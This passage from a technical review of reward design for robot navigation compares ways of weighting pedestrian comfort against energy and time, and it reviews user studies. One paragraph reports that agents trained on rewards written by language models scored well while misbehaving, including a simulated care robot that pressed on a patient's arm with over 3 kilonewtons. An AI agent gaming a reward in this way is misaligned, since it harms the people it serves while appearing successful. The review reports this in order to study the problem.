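Booth and colleagues tested whether a reward tuned this way still works when the discount factor, learning rate or algorithm changes. Their agent moved around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another, and had to avoid hunger for as many steps as possible. It could eat only when it was not thirsty. They ranked 5,196 rewards under each setting by how well the trained agents did, and the rankings were largely uncorrelated from one setting to another.

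Booth and colleagues also asked 30 experts to train the best agent they could in this small environment. Of these, 68% overfitted their reward to their own algorithm or settings. Worse, 53% wrote a reward whose best policy did not perform the task they had in mind. The study found that experts tend to score how good each step is on its own, although the agent adds up the scores over the whole trip.

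Designers can easily make the same mistake when setting comfort weights. In RLSLM, for instance, a designer who compares the penalties for a single step will overlook the goal bonus, which affects the route far more.

Feedback on the weights seems to help people choose them. Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to set the eight weights in Lunar Lander so that they matched an expert's preferences between pairs of video clips. All of them could see each clip's return under their current weights, and six also saw a score from −1 to 1 for how well the reward's ranking agreed with the expert's. Agents trained on those six participants' rewards landed on the pad in 63% of attempts, compared with 20% for the other five. The size of the effect is very uncertain because the groups were so small, and the figures for the group of five suggest that one person succeeded almost completely and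 four failed. Participants adjusted their weights 44 times on average with the score and 50 times without it, so the score hardly reduced the work of tuning.

Language models can now tune the weights by writing a reward, training an agent on it and revising the reward based on the results. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares such systems and finds that most of the rewards they write are weighted sums, and that later rounds mainly adjust the coefficients. Some of the resulting agents scored well while behaving in ways no one would want. For example, a simulated care robot meant to scratch a patient's itch got a good score while pressing on the arm with over 3 kilonewtons of force, roughly the weight of 300 kg. Automatic tuning saves labour, but it still needs a correct measure of comfort.

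A bad weight can also go unnoticed until the agent gets better at its task. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) uses the term "misweighting" for a reward that has the right objectives but gives them the wrong relative importance. In its traffic simulation, penalising acceleration too little did no harm, but penalising lane changes too little made the outcome suddenly worse as the researchers used larger networks. A designer who moves to a larger network should therefore recheck the weight.

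### Sweeps and calibration in simulation

In a sweep, the designer trains agents at several weights, compares them and picks one, as Kou and colleagues did with σ and Soualhi and colleagues did with λ. This at least shows the designer the alternatives, but it assumes that the simulated scenes resemble the real ones and that somebody can tell from the results which trade-off is right. A sweep also takes a lot of training. With three runs of ten million steps per setting, as Soualhi and colleagues used, 11 weights would take 330 million steps. Spacing the weights equally can waste much of that training. If clearance grows with the cube root of the weight, as in the RLSLM example, multiplying the weight by a constant factor each time makes more sense than adding a constant amount.

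Calibration leaves the picking to a formula. Jafari, Nguyen and Liu (2026), in *Stability and Comfort in Mobile Robot-Pedestrian Interactions*, steer a robot with virtual forces that push it away from people and pull it towards its goal. To set the strength and range of these forces, they simulated hundreds of encounters on a sidewalk and looked for the settings with the highest sum of two scores:

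I_Q = I_t + I_v, with I_t = 1 − exp(−T) and I_v = v/v_max

T represents comfort and is the shortest time to collision during the encounter, in seconds, based on the speed at which the robot and the pedestrian approach each other. The variable v is the robot's average speed near the pedestrian, and v_max is 2.5 m/s.

The choice of v_max changes how much speed counts relative to T, even though the sum looks like an even split. Near the chosen values, going 0.25 m/s faster adds 0.1 to the speed score, which offsets a drop in T from 1.1 to about 0.84 seconds. If v_max were 5 m/s, the same increase in speed would offset only half that drop.

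Jafari and colleagues also had to rule out extreme solutions. A robot that stands still threatens no one but delivers nothing, and one that moves at full speed and forces pedestrians to jump aside can have a high total score. By their formula, full speed with T at only 0.2 seconds would score 1.18, the same as their calibrated standard model. They therefore required a comfort score above 0.65 and a speed score above 0.4. The standard model's comfort score was 0.67, just over the minimum, so the minimum may have influenced the result more than the equal weights did.

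This method relies on several assumptions. The robot was calibrated against a simulated pedestrian that, like the robot, follows a social force model. The link between T and comfort comes from studies of e-scooters. The two calibrated models had nearly the same total scores in simulation, 1.18 and 1.16, but their comfort and speed scores differed much more in trials with people.

### Inferring the weight from human paths

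A designer can try to work out which weight people use instead of choosing one. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from recorded paths, assumes the walkers were maximising some reward, and looks for the weights that make their paths the best. According to Knox and colleagues, these methods traditionally take the terms of the reward as given and learn only their weights. The designer also has no obvious way to check the result without already knowing the right reward.

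The inferred weight is sensitive to small errors in the measured paths. In the 10 m room, the best clearance grows roughly with the cube root of the weight, so the inferred weight grows with the cube of the observed clearance. A walker who passes at 1 m appears to weigh intrusion about twice as heavily as one who passes at 0.8 m. A 10% error in the measured clearance changes the inferred weight by about a third.

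Some choices, such as the middle of the three routes, don't minimise the weighted sum of the two scores at any weight. An inference method that assumes people minimise this sum will treat the choice of the middle route as a mistake, although the person may have a limit on how much they are willing to intrude.

A weight inferred from pedestrians' paths also has to suit robots. Zhu and colleagues object to having two-legged robots imitate pedestrians because the robots move differently and have much tighter physical limits. In their simulation, pedestrians walk at 1 m/s and Digit at no more than 0.4 m/s. A person can leave little room and still step aside at the last moment, but a slower robot that copies this clearance may not be able to. Pedestrians also use their own energy to make detours, so we can use their paths to estimate how much effort they will spend on keeping clear of others,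 but not how much electricity a stranger would want a company's robot to spend on doing the same.

### When the weight is too low or too high

If the weight on comfort is too low, the robot takes the short route even when this disturbs people. It passes them at arm's length, cuts between people who are talking, or relies on people to get out of its way. In a simulator, this behavior can look highly efficient.

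If the weight is too high, the robot first takes long detours and eventually stops. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, described the extreme case as the freezing robot problem. In a complex enough crowd, the planner rates every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stands still or makes unnecessary manoeuvres. Trautman and Krause showed that uncertainty about where people will go has little to do with freezing. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) explains that a robot can freeze even with perfect predictions if it has no model of how people and robots make room for each other. In a dense crowd, a free path often opens only because somebody steps aside.

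*Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* tested a planner that models how people cooperate with the robot. The paper reports that this planner did about as well as human operators at close to one person per square metre, and that one that did not model cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. Lowering the comfort weight is therefore not the only way to stop a robot from freezing, and it may be the wrong one if the robot freezes because its planner doesn't account for people making room.

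Trautman and Krause studied freezing in planners that avoid collisions, but *Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments* (2026) reports that trained agents often freeze in crowds too. Zhang and colleagues blame large collision penalties, and large comfort penalties can have the same effect. Under the Digit reward, a complete trip has an undiscounted return of about 2.8. With a discomfort penalty of 0.6, five steps (two seconds) inside people's zones cancel all of it, so standing still in an empty spot has a higher return. With a penalty of 0.1, canceling it takes 28 steps. Zhu and colleagues also penalize the robot only once per step, however many zones it is in, to keep it from becoming too cautious.

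A penalty for each step discourages freezing, because a robot that stands still keeps accumulating it. Vaglio and colleagues use one for this reason, and offset part of it when the robot moves forward quickly. An accurate energy term would instead encourage freezing, because a robot that draws 23 W standing and 33 W driving saves energy by staying where it is. A designer who replaces the step penalty with measured energy use may therefore have to add a separate incentive to reach the goal.

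Freezing can also begin during training. Knox and colleagues explain that an agent that still drives badly may correctly learn that moving isn't worth the risk, and then never practise enough to improve. They suggest starting with a small collision penalty and raising it to its proper value as the agent gets better. A designer could raise the comfort weight in the same way, but would still have to choose the right final value.

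A robot that often freezes can still score well on comfort. In Zhou and colleagues' sparse-crowd test, a robot steered by a social force model had the lowest discomfort rate of any method, 0.8%, but ran out of time in 38.8% of its trips, which they say is typically due to freezing. Their overall score weights safety at 0.40, success at 0.25, comfort at 0.15, smoothness at 0.12 and efficiency at 0.08. The social force robot scored 0.791 overall and reached its goal in 60% of trips, while a robot steered by ORCA scored 0.790 and reached its goal in 96%. Moving 0.10 of the weight from safety to success would put ORCA ahead by about 0.81 to 0.75.

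### Who pays and who is intruded on

Energy use and intrusion affect different people, though this report has so far treated both as burdens on a single designer. In a shopping mall, the operator pays for the electricity and bears the delay, while the people the robot passes put up with the intrusion. The weight determines how much the operator has to spend for the benefit of those people.

Knox and colleagues say a driving reward should reflect the interests of pedestrians and local residents as well as those of passengers, manufacturers and regulators. They add that the right weights may differ between regions and even for the same car in different situations. But bystanders have no say in any of the usual ways of setting a weight. In trial and error, the designer judges the result. In the study by Muslimani and colleagues, one of the researchers served as the expert whose preferences were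 used. That is acceptable for a moon-landing task, which has no bystanders, but would not be for navigation in a hospital corridor.

The operator also gets much better feedback about energy use and delays than about comfort. Late deliveries and flat batteries show up in the records, while a person who steps aside in annoyance usually says nothing. If the operator keeps adjusting the comfort weight in response to complaints from its own staff, the weight will probably drift downwards.

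Whether a detour is worthwhile depends on which costs are counted. Suppose a person would pay 0.01 cents to avoid a close pass. That is 200 times what the operator pays for the energy of the 27 cm detour, so if only energy counts, the robot should always take it. But the detour also takes a quarter of a second, which costs about 0.04 cents if the robot's time is worth 5 dollars an hour. If time counts too, the robot should take the detour only when at least four people benefit. Prices based on what people would pay also give more weight to those with more money, which is hard to defend in a public corridor.

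A total also doesn't show how discomfort is distributed among people. If a robot passes the same receptionist forty times a day, the average discomfort over all trips and bystanders may be low even though the receptionist gets most of it. A weighted sum is the same for forty intrusions on one person as for one intrusion on each of forty people. To distinguish these cases, the designer would have to count intrusions for each person or place and decide how much worse the fortieth pass is than the first.

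## Replacing one fixed weight: adjustable preferences and hard limits

An agent trained with a fixed weight trades energy for comfort at the same rate everywhere, whether it is crossing an empty lobby or a hospital ward at night. If the rate is wrong, the designer has to retrain the agent. Researchers have tried to avoid this by making the weights an input that users can change after training, by having another program choose them, or by replacing the weight on comfort with a limit on intrusion.

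### One policy for many weights

A preference-conditioned policy receives the reward weights along with the agent's observations. During training, the program repeatedly draws new weights, gives them to the policy and uses the same weights to calculate the reward. The policy learns how to move under any of them, so a user can later change how the agent moves by changing the weights.

De Heuvel, Sethuraman and Bennewitz (2024), in *Demonstration-Enhanced Adaptive Multi-Objective Robot Navigation*, trained such a policy for a robot that moves near a person. An earlier system could only choose from a fixed list of accelerations, while theirs sets speed and turning rate freely. The reward at each step is:

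r = r_core + w₁·r_demo + w₂·r_distance + w₃·r_efficiency

The three weights add up to 1. The core term gives 125 for each metre of progress and −1,000 for a collision. The distance term is −10·((2 − d)/1.7)² when the robot is less than 2 m from the person, and zero otherwise. The efficiency term is −10 at every step, so it penalises time, not energy. The demonstration term rewards the robot for following an example path. The researchers designed this path themselves, as a circle around the person.

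They trained the policy in simulation with one person standing between the start and the goal. In 100 test trips at each of 33 weight settings, it reached the goal every time. With all the weight on keeping distance from the person, its closest approach averaged 1.18 m, compared with 0.64 m for a policy trained on the core term alone. The method estimates the return for each objective separately and encourages those estimates to align with the weights. A standard algorithm that only received the weights as input had a success rate of at most 54.5%.

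Under this reward, the robot should have kept farther away than 1.18 m. With all the weight on distance and no discounting, a detour carries no penalty, so the best policy would stay 2 m away wherever there was room. Obstacles may sometimes have prevented this, but the policy was probably also suboptimal. Turning the weight all the way up therefore doesn't guarantee a user the full 2 m.

The policy's training included no moving people. When a person walked towards it, it avoided a collision but swerved abruptly, and the swerves were even sharper on two real robots. De Heuvel and colleagues did not ask anyone to rate its behaviour.

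### Inferring weights from comparisons

Few people could say whether they want a weight of 0.3 or 0.6 on distance. In *Promptable Behaviors*, Hwang, Weihs and colleagues (2023) inferred the weights from people's answers to easier questions. Their agent searched simulated houses for objects. Its five objectives, none of which covered human comfort, were saving time, taking a short path, exploring the house, seeing many objects and staying safe (not hitting things or getting stuck).

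In one method, users watched two trips and chose the better one. If r₁ and r₂ list the two trips' scores on each objective, the method assumes that a user with weights w prefers the first trip with this probability:

P = exp(w·r₁) / (exp(w·r₁) + exp(w·r₂))

It then looks for the weights that make the user's answers most likely. In another version, users compared small groups of trips, where all the trips in a group came from the same weights. This makes the effect of the weights easier to see.

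Hwang and colleagues compared the inferred weights with weights that experts had chosen for five scenarios, using a score (cosine similarity) that is 1 when the proportions are identical. Weights inferred from 25 comparisons between groups of two trips scored 0.935. Those inferred from comparisons between single trips scored 0.358 after 50 answers and 0.897 after 500. Weights that ChatGPT derived from a written instruction scored 0.614 at best. This is a modest score, because equal weights on all five objectives would score 0.45 against an expert who cared about only one objective and 0.63 against one who split the weight evenly between two.

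They also showed people a scenario and two trips, one of which the agent had made for that scenario. People preferred that trip 65% of the time when the weights came from group comparisons and 60% when they came from language, compared with 50% for random guessing. Of the evaluations described here, this one comes closest to measuring how often inferred weights give people what they want.

### From a sentence to four weights

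*Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (Sethuraman, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) lets a user's preferences depend on the surroundings, whereas Hwang and colleagues assumed they stay constant. A vision-language model describes the robot's camera image, including the type of room, the lighting, the objects and whether people are present. A language model turns a user's request, such as keeping clear of people, into a written rule for that context and stores it. Another language model reads the description and the rules and sets four weights between 0 and 1, for efficiency, distance from obstacles, distance from people and speed. The weights are inputs to a preference-conditioned policy based on the one by de Heuvel and colleagues.

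Accuracy depended heavily on the language model. In 27 scenes with weights the researchers had set by hand, the best model's average error was between 0.04 and 0.14, depending on the objective. Another model's average error on the weight for distance from people was 0.81, almost the whole scale. All the models tested are now old, so current ones may well do better.

The researchers chose the correct answers themselves, so these errors don't measure how often the weights matched what users wanted. In a separate study, 24 participants described how a robot should move through rooms shown in pictures, then rated the resulting rules and explanations. The better of two models scored 6.35 out of 7 for the clarity of its rules. But the participants never saw a robot act on the weights, so this study doesn't measure how often the weights matched what they wanted either.

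Sethuraman and colleagues ran the system on a real robot, five times per request. The last column of the table is path length divided by average speed.

| Place and request | Average speed | Average distance from person | Path length | Approximate duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office, no request | 0.23 m/s | 1.01 m | 2.82 m | 12 s |
| Office, keep away from people | 0.17 m/s | 1.25 m | 2.66 m | 16 s |
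| Home, no request | 0.24 m/s | 1.42 m | 3.26 m | 14 s |
| Home, keep away from people | 0.09 m/s | 2.01 m | 3.88 m | 43 s |
| Home, be efficient | 0.09 m/s | 1.94 m | 2.96 m | 33 s |

The robot kept further away when asked to, and a similar test in a supermarket gave the same result. When asked to be efficient, the robot took a 9% shorter path, which Sethuraman and colleagues count as a success, but the trip took more than twice as long. For a robot whose electronics draw 23 W, that would also more than double the energy. The language model sets all four weights at once, so it may have slowed the robot down while giving priority to a short path.

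The system is also slow to respond. Describing the scene takes about 10 seconds, updating the rules takes 6, and setting the weights takes 3. The policy keeps steering the robot meanwhile, but without a stored rule, a request made at the start of one of these trips might take effect only after the robot has arrived.

The designer still has to write the objectives themselves. The distance term of de Heuvel and colleagues, for example, ends at 2 m and does not depend on which way the person faces, so no choice of weights will teach the robot to prefer passing behind people.

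### Weights that change with the scene

A program can also adjust the weights without asking anyone. *Adaptive Social Force Window Planner with Reinforcement Learning* (Martini, Ostuni and colleagues, 2024) builds on a planner that simulates many short arcs and picks the one with the lowest weighted cost. Its five costs cover obstacles, speed, distance to the next waypoint, direction to that waypoint, and the forces between the robot and people in a social force model. A neural network resets the weights twice a second, based on the positions of nearby people and obstacles.

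In simulation, they compared this planner with one that used fixed weights tuned by an expert and one that had no social cost. They report average success rates of 89%, 76.67% and 58.57%, respectively. These averages match their detailed results only if one leaves out the last two of the twelve scenarios and, for each planner, any scenario in which it never succeeded. Over all twelve, the rates are 88%, 67.5% and 46%, so the adaptive planner's advantage is larger than reported.

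In the eleven scenarios where both social planners succeeded at least once, the adaptive one was faster, taking about 23 seconds on average instead of 30, but it was more intrusive in nine of them, as measured by social forces per step. Martini and colleagues did not collect ratings from people.

The network still learned from a reward with fixed weights, which the designers set by hand, including 10 for progress, 2 for closeness to people and 2.5 for social forces. They also limited the social weight to between 0.5 and 3. The network can adapt how the robot moves in each scene, but the designers still decide what counts as a good compromise.

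Newer work questions whether a list of weights is the right control. *SoGuDiff* (2026) argues that preference-conditioned policies choose one action at a time and commit to a single kind of solution, even where several would work. Its planner generates whole stretches of path and separates a style's requested value from its strength. In principle, a user could then set a distance and how strictly the robot should keep it, two choices that a single weight combines.

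### A limit instead of a weight

A designer who knows how much intrusion is acceptable can state it directly. If E is the energy, I the intrusion and c the cap, the task becomes:

minimise E, subject to I ≤ c

A standard way to solve this is to add the excess intrusion to the cost, multiplied by a number λ, called a Lagrange multiplier:

L = E + λ·(I − c), with λ ≥ 0

For any given λ, the part −λc is the same on every route, so the best route is the one with the lowest E + λI. This is the familiar weighted sum, with λ as the weight. The difference is that training adjusts λ after measuring the average intrusion Ī:

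λ ← max(0, λ + η·(Ī − c))

λ rises when the agent's intrusion exceeds the cap, making comfort count for more, and falls when intrusion stays below the cap. The constant η sets the size of each adjustment.

The 20 kg robot in the 10 m room needs about 6.6s² J of extra energy to sidestep by s metres. If intrusion is 1/s, which is roughly how the total penalty falls in RLSLM, the sidestep with the lowest weighted sum is the cube root of λ/13.2. The table shows the first rounds with a cap of 1, a starting λ of 5 and η = 10.

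| Round | λ | Best sidestep | Intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 0.72 m | 1.38 |
| 2 | 8.8 | 0.87 m | 1.14 |
| 3 | 10.3 | 0.92 m | 1.09 |
| 4 | 11.1 | 0.94 m | 1.06 |
| Eventually | 13.2 | 1.00 m | 1.00 |

The designer doesn't have to guess that a metre of clearance requires a weight of 13.2. In practice, the agent improves its route only slightly between small adjustments to the weight, λ, and the route and weight converge together.

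### Caps in simulated crowds

In *SoNIC*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a robot this way among 20 simulated pedestrians in a 12 m by 12 m area. They drew a 25 cm buffer around each person and circles around the person's predicted positions over the next two steps. The circles grow when recent predictions have been poor. The robot's intrusion at each step is its greatest depth inside any of these zones, and the cap limits the total over a trip to about 0.16 m on average.

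The capped robot spent 2.72% of its time in places that people were about to occupy and took 17.5 seconds per trip. A robot with a fixed penalty for the same intrusions spent 6.68% of its time in such places but took 13.5 seconds per trip. The experiment included only one size of fixed penalty. A larger one might have produced much the same behaviour as the cap, so the comparison mainly shows that training produced a stricter weight than the one the designers chose.

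*Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows how behaviour changes with the cap. The first column of the table converts the paper's limits to metres.

| Cap on total intrusion per trip | Successful trips | Average time | Share of time intruding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 m | 96.96% | 18.5 s | 2.73% |
| 0.24 m | 96.72% | 16.2 s | 3.59% |
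| 0.32 m | 94.56% | 13.6 s | 5.61% |
| 0.40 m | 94.32% | 13.5 s | 6.62% |
| 0.48 m | 93.76% | 13.0 s | 7.31% |

The strictest cap reduces the time spent intruding from about 0.95 to 0.5 seconds per trip and adds 5.5 seconds to the journey. Path length also rises, from 19.45 to 25.24 m. These lengths are doubtful, because a robot with a stated top speed of 1 m/s can't cover 25 m in 18.5 seconds, but the increase is consistent with the longer journey time. Yao and colleagues recommend the lowest cap at which training still converges.

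If no route can meet the cap on intrusion, λ keeps rising. The training signal combines the two goals as (A_R − λA_C)/(1 + λ), where A_R and A_C measure how far a movement's reward and intrusion are above or below usual. At λ = 99, intrusion has 99% of the weight and reaching the goal hardly matters, so an impossible cap can freeze the robot just as an excessive fixed weight can.

A total of 0.16 m could also mean either one step at a depth of 16 cm or sixteen steps at 1 cm. If the designer halves the duration of each step, the same total allows only half as much time at a given depth. The designer still has to choose the 25 cm buffer, how intrusion adds up, and the cap itself.

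The cap applies only to the average over many trips. In the three-route example, the robot could meet a cap of 7 by taking the straight route, with its intrusion of 10, on 70% of trips and the wide one on the rest. A limit on each trip would rule this out, but the multiplier method doesn't enforce one. As long as intruding saves energy, the agent's average intrusion will also rise to the cap, because the agent isn't rewarded for staying below it.

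### Are caps easier to adjust than weights?

In *Navigating the Proximity-Safety Balance*, Gong, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested this with a robot that follows one person through a simulated crowd of 39 others. The robot has to stay close to that person without running into anyone. They set limits for following distance, closeness to people and closeness to obstacles, each with its own multiplier. They then tightened one of the first two limits by about 11% and loosened the other by the same amount. For comparison, they doubled one weight at a time in an ordinary weighted reward.

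| Setting | Trips with a collision with a person | Trips in which the robot lost its target | Average following distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits favour other people | 8.80% | 10.08% | 2.54 m |
| Balanced limits | 10.72% | 5.76% | 2.35 m |
| Limits favour following | 14.24% | 3.20% | 2.23 m |
| Double weight on other people | 12.80% | 7.68% | 2.28 m |
| Equal weights | 12.88% | 8.08% | 2.26 m |
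| Double weight on following | 15.44% | 8.72% | 2.26 m |

The limits moved the behaviour in the intended direction every time. Doubling the weight on other people changed almost nothing, and doubling the weight on following made the robot lose its target slightly more often. Gong and colleagues should have tried much larger changes to the weights before concluding that weights fundamentally cannot offer such direct control. If clearance grows with the cube root of the weight, as it roughly does in RLSLM, doubling the weight increases clearance by only about a quarter. Still, the result suggests that limits save the designer a lot of trial and error.

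On a real robot, the policy completed seven of ten runs. The failures came from missed obstacles, inaccurate boundaries and a person who walked faster than the robot could drive.

The limits, such as 3.2 or 4.0, depend on a personal distance of 1 m, a safety margin and penalty coefficients that the designers chose. They are not in metres or seconds, so a limit of 3.6 has no obvious meaning to anyone who doesn't know those values.

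### Strict priorities

A strict priority order, also called a lexicographic order, needs no weight or cap. The agent first finds the behaviours that are best on the most important objective, then chooses among them by the next one. If collisions come first, intrusion second and energy third, no energy saving can justify even the slightest extra intrusion.

This works only if the comfort term reaches zero somewhere. With a penalty that ends at 1.2 m, the robot in the 10 m room would take the 10.29 m path, the shortest that incurs no penalty. RLSLM's field never reaches zero, so the robot would detour as far as the walls allowed for ever smaller reductions in discomfort, and energy would hardly ever affect its path. A designer can prevent this by treating small differences in intrusion as ties, but must then set a threshold for those differences, which brings back a number much like a cap.

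The order must also include reaching the goal. If comfort ranks above the goal, the best behaviour is to stay in an empty corner. If the goal ranks first, comfort second and time third, the robot may wait until everyone has left. A deadline solves this, but the designer has to set it by hand too.

Some systems only appear to have strict priorities. Sethuraman and colleagues describe reaching the goal and avoiding collisions as non-negotiable, and their language model is supposed to reject rules that conflict with them. But their policy is based on the reward of de Heuvel and colleagues, in which a collision is just a large penalty. When all the weight is on efficiency, a 20-second delay lowers the return by 1,000, the same amount as a collision, not counting the progress the robot loses by crashing.

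### Whose preference counts

In De Heuvel and colleagues' method, the robot follows only one person's preferences. In a shared space, the designer must also decide how to combine several people's comfort. *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception* penalises only the robot's closeness to the nearest person, and Yao and colleagues count only the deepest intrusion. Under Yao and colleagues' rule, once a robot is 10 cm inside one person's zone, entering four other people's zones by 9 cm adds nothing to the penalty.

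*SINRL* (2025) instead adds up a reward from each person nearby. The reward is lower when the robot's velocity differs from the person's and when the robot enters their personal space. Each person's reward has its own scaling factor, so somebody has to decide whether a patient should count more than a visitor. With equal factors, mild discomfort for many people can outweigh severe discomfort for one.

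Language makes it easier for people to state a preference, but it doesn't settle disagreements. In Sethuraman and colleagues' system, a new rule replaces any older one that contradicts it, so the robot follows whoever spoke last. They acknowledge that the robot should ask users about such conflicts. The system also has only one weight for distance from people, so it cannot give extra room only to the person who asked for it. If one shopper asks for more room, the robot keeps farther from everyone in the aisle, and people who say nothing have no influence on the weight.

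A sensible compromise would be for a building's operator to set a minimum distance for everyone and let individuals ask for more. The robot would then need a separate limit for each person. If two people stand on opposite sides of a 3 m corridor and both want 2 m, the robot can't pass between them and keep both distances. It has to wait, take another route or intrude on someone, and the designer has to decide in advance which.

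## How people rate agents that follow hand-written social rules

A limit or a well-chosen weight can keep a robot at the distance its designer intended, but few researchers have asked the people it passes whether they like the result. The answers are also easy to misread. People may prefer a robot with a comfort term to one without and still not want either in their corridor. Or they may like it because it moves slowly or smoothly, in which case a designer could get the same approval without a comfort term.

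### RLSLM in virtual reality

Kou and colleagues had 30 university students and staff, aged 18 to 29, rate the trained RLSLM agent. Each participant wore a headset and took the place of someone standing in a virtual scene while the agent walked past. Some scenes contained one person and others three, some of whom faced each other as if in conversation. Participants saw every scene with three agents, one following RLSLM, one following Kirby's 2009 COMPANION planner, and one following n-Body, a 2011 collision-avoidance rule better known as ORCA. The agents appeared in random order. One of the 50 scenes was a duplicate, so the analysis covers 49 scenes and about 4,400 ratings.

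On a scale from 1 to 5, RLSLM averaged 4.21, 1.12 more than the better of the two baselines. The choice of agent accounted for about half the variation in ratings (generalised η² = 0.525), and RLSLM was rated highest both with one person in the scene and with three. The statistical test treats the participants, but not the scenes, as a sample from a larger population. The result would therefore very probably hold for similar people rating these 49 scenes, but it is less certain for other rooms.

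RLSLM and n-Body both scored higher with three people than with one, but this may be due to where the participant stood rather than how well the agents treat groups. A participant alone in a scene always stood near the straight line from the agent to its goal, so the agent had to go around them. In scenes with three people, the participant took the place of one chosen at random, who may have stood further from the agent's path.

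### What a score of 4.21 measures

In the main text, Kou and colleagues describe the scale as running from discomfort to maximum comfort. In the appendix, however, a 2 means "impolite or inefficient", a 4 means "polite and efficient", and participants judge both how comfortable they felt and whether the path made sense. An agent that took a long detour could therefore lose points even if the person felt comfortable. If a designer tuned the social weight σ to maximise this score, the agent would keep the distance that raters consider the best compromise between comfort and efficiency, which may be closer than the distance they find most comfortable.

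Participants also knew more than a bystander usually does. Before each walk, they looked at where everyone stood and where the agent would start and finish, and during the walk they heard its footsteps. This information helps people judge a path, but it removes much of the uncertainty about where a robot is going. The people in the scenes stood still, and the agent followed a path computed in advance, so it couldn't respond if a participant leaned or stepped away.

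Kou and colleagues smoothed their agent's jagged paths before people rated them, but they do not mention smoothing the two baselines' paths. In Guillén Ruiz and colleagues' video study, replacing a zigzag with a smooth curve raised the social appropriateness rating by 0.88 points, so even a modest difference in smoothness could account for part of RLSLM's lead.

The baselines are planners from 2009 and 2011, so the abstract is generous in calling them state of the art. ORCA is especially easy to beat here because it only avoids collisions and assumes that the other person will do part of the avoiding, which nobody in these scenes did. COMPANION is a fairer comparison because it includes personal space. The study didn't test any other trained policy, so we don't know whether the social locomotion model makes a better comfort term than Hall's zones or a plain distance penalty would.

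Kou and colleagues also claim that the rating establishes "a new Pareto frontier in the trade-off between comfort and efficiency". The agent with the highest comfort rating is always on the Pareto front, however long its path, because no other agent beats it on comfort. To show that RLSLM dominates the other two agents, they would have to show that its paths are at least as short. They plot path lengths for each scene but report no statistical test of efficiency. Since the rating scale already rewards efficiency, a plot of ratings against path length would count efficiency twice.

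People rated the paths the program produced, and the reward formula printed in the paper would probably produce different paths. A designer who copies that formula therefore can't count on a score of 4.21.

In a 2022 experiment, the social locomotion model guided a real robot's navigation algorithm directly, without a trained policy. The comfort ratings suggest that people like the model outside a headset too, and the robot also behaved more like a person than it did with older algorithms. But members of the 2022 team also worked on RLSLM, and both experiments used only older algorithms for comparison. No independent group has yet repeated either result.

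### Pepper with and without social rules

*The implications of robot navigation in social space* (Nikolovska, Maurelli and Kappas, 2026) compares people's ratings of the same robot with and without its social rules, a comparison missing from the RLSLM experiment. Forty people from a university, with an average age of 24, each sat in an office-like room while Pepper, a humanoid robot on wheels, drove around six times, three times with each version. They thought the robot was assessing the environment and did not know there were two versions.

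The plain version treated the seated person like any other obstacle. The social version used the same planner and top speed (0.55 m/s) but added five rules:

- It avoided the space close to the person.
- It approached the person only from the front, within an angle of about 120°.
- It preferred to pass on the right.
- It slowed down within about 1.2 m of the person and stopped briefly if it came close in front of them.
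- It turned its head towards the person when it stopped.

The table shows seven of the ten ratings.

| Rating | Plain | Social | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural and smooth movement (0–100) | 45.1 | 55.8 | < 0.001 |
| "I would want the robot to move like this" (0–100) | 47.3 | 56.4 | 0.002 |
| Warmth (1–5) | 3.16 | 3.69 | 0.003 |
| Safety (1–7) | 4.92 | 5.31 | 0.047 |
| Intelligence (1–7) | 4.58 | 4.78 | 0.158 |
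| Competence (1–5) | 3.75 | 3.88 | 0.320 |
| Discomfort (1–5) | 2.20 | 2.05 | 0.455 |

People liked the social version better. The results for naturalness, preference and warmth are solid, but the safety result would not remain significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons. With ten ratings, one or two can easily reach p < 0.05 by chance. Nikolovska and colleagues had also predicted that a majority would choose the social version. They consider this confirmed, but they rely on average ratings rather than a count of how many people chose each version.

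The last row matters most to a designer using a comfort term. The social rules did not measurably reduce discomfort, although Nikolovska and colleagues had expected them to. Discomfort was 0.15 points lower with the rules, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a reduction of about 0.55 to an increase of about 0.25, so a useful reduction is still possible. Nikolovska and colleagues suggest that Pepper's friendly appearance left little discomfort to remove. The same may be true of any slow robot that drives past a seated person without bumping into them. If so, a longer path makes the robot seem nicer but hardly makes anyone more comfortable.

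### Two planners and a person with a remote control

People are less relaxed when they meet a fast robot head-on in a corridor. Jafari and colleagues had 32 volunteers, 22 men and 10 women, walk towards an oncoming robot in a hallway 3.2 m wide. The robot used one of two planners that they had calibrated. The virtual force between robot and person depends on distance in the standard planner and on time to collision in the other.

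For comparison, trained operators steered the robot by remote control at a fixed speed of 1.4 or 2.8 m/s. The walkers believed the robot was always driving itself. Each walker did five trials with each planner and five with one of the two remote-controlled speeds, for 480 trials in all. After each trial, they gave ratings from 1 to 5 for their comfort and for the robot's smoothness, distance and speed.

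| Robot steered by | Speed near the walker | Closest approach | Comfort | Smoothness | Distance | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance-based forces | 1.85 m/s | 0.73 m | 2.97 | 3.92 | 2.86 | 3.19 |
| Time-based forces | 0.72 m/s | 0.99 m | 3.52 | 3.51 | 3.66 | 3.80 |
| Operator, slower | 1.42 m/s | 0.95 m | 4.04 | 4.43 | 3.81 | 4.28 |
| Operator, faster | 2.85 m/s | 1.02 m | 3.54 | 4.31 | 3.55 | 3.17 |

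Walkers were more comfortable with the time-based planner than with the distance-based one (p < 0.005). They were more comfortable still with the slower operator, though this difference was borderline (p = 0.05). They were about as comfortable with the faster operator as with the time-based planner, even though the operator drove four times as fast. Only 16 people experienced both, so the study could have missed a moderate difference in either direction.

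The operators could steer but not brake. In pilot tests where they could choose their speed, they often slowed down, so Jafari and colleagues warn against treating the steering-only trials as the best a human driver could do. Even without being able to brake, the slower operator beat both planners, so planners clearly have room to improve.

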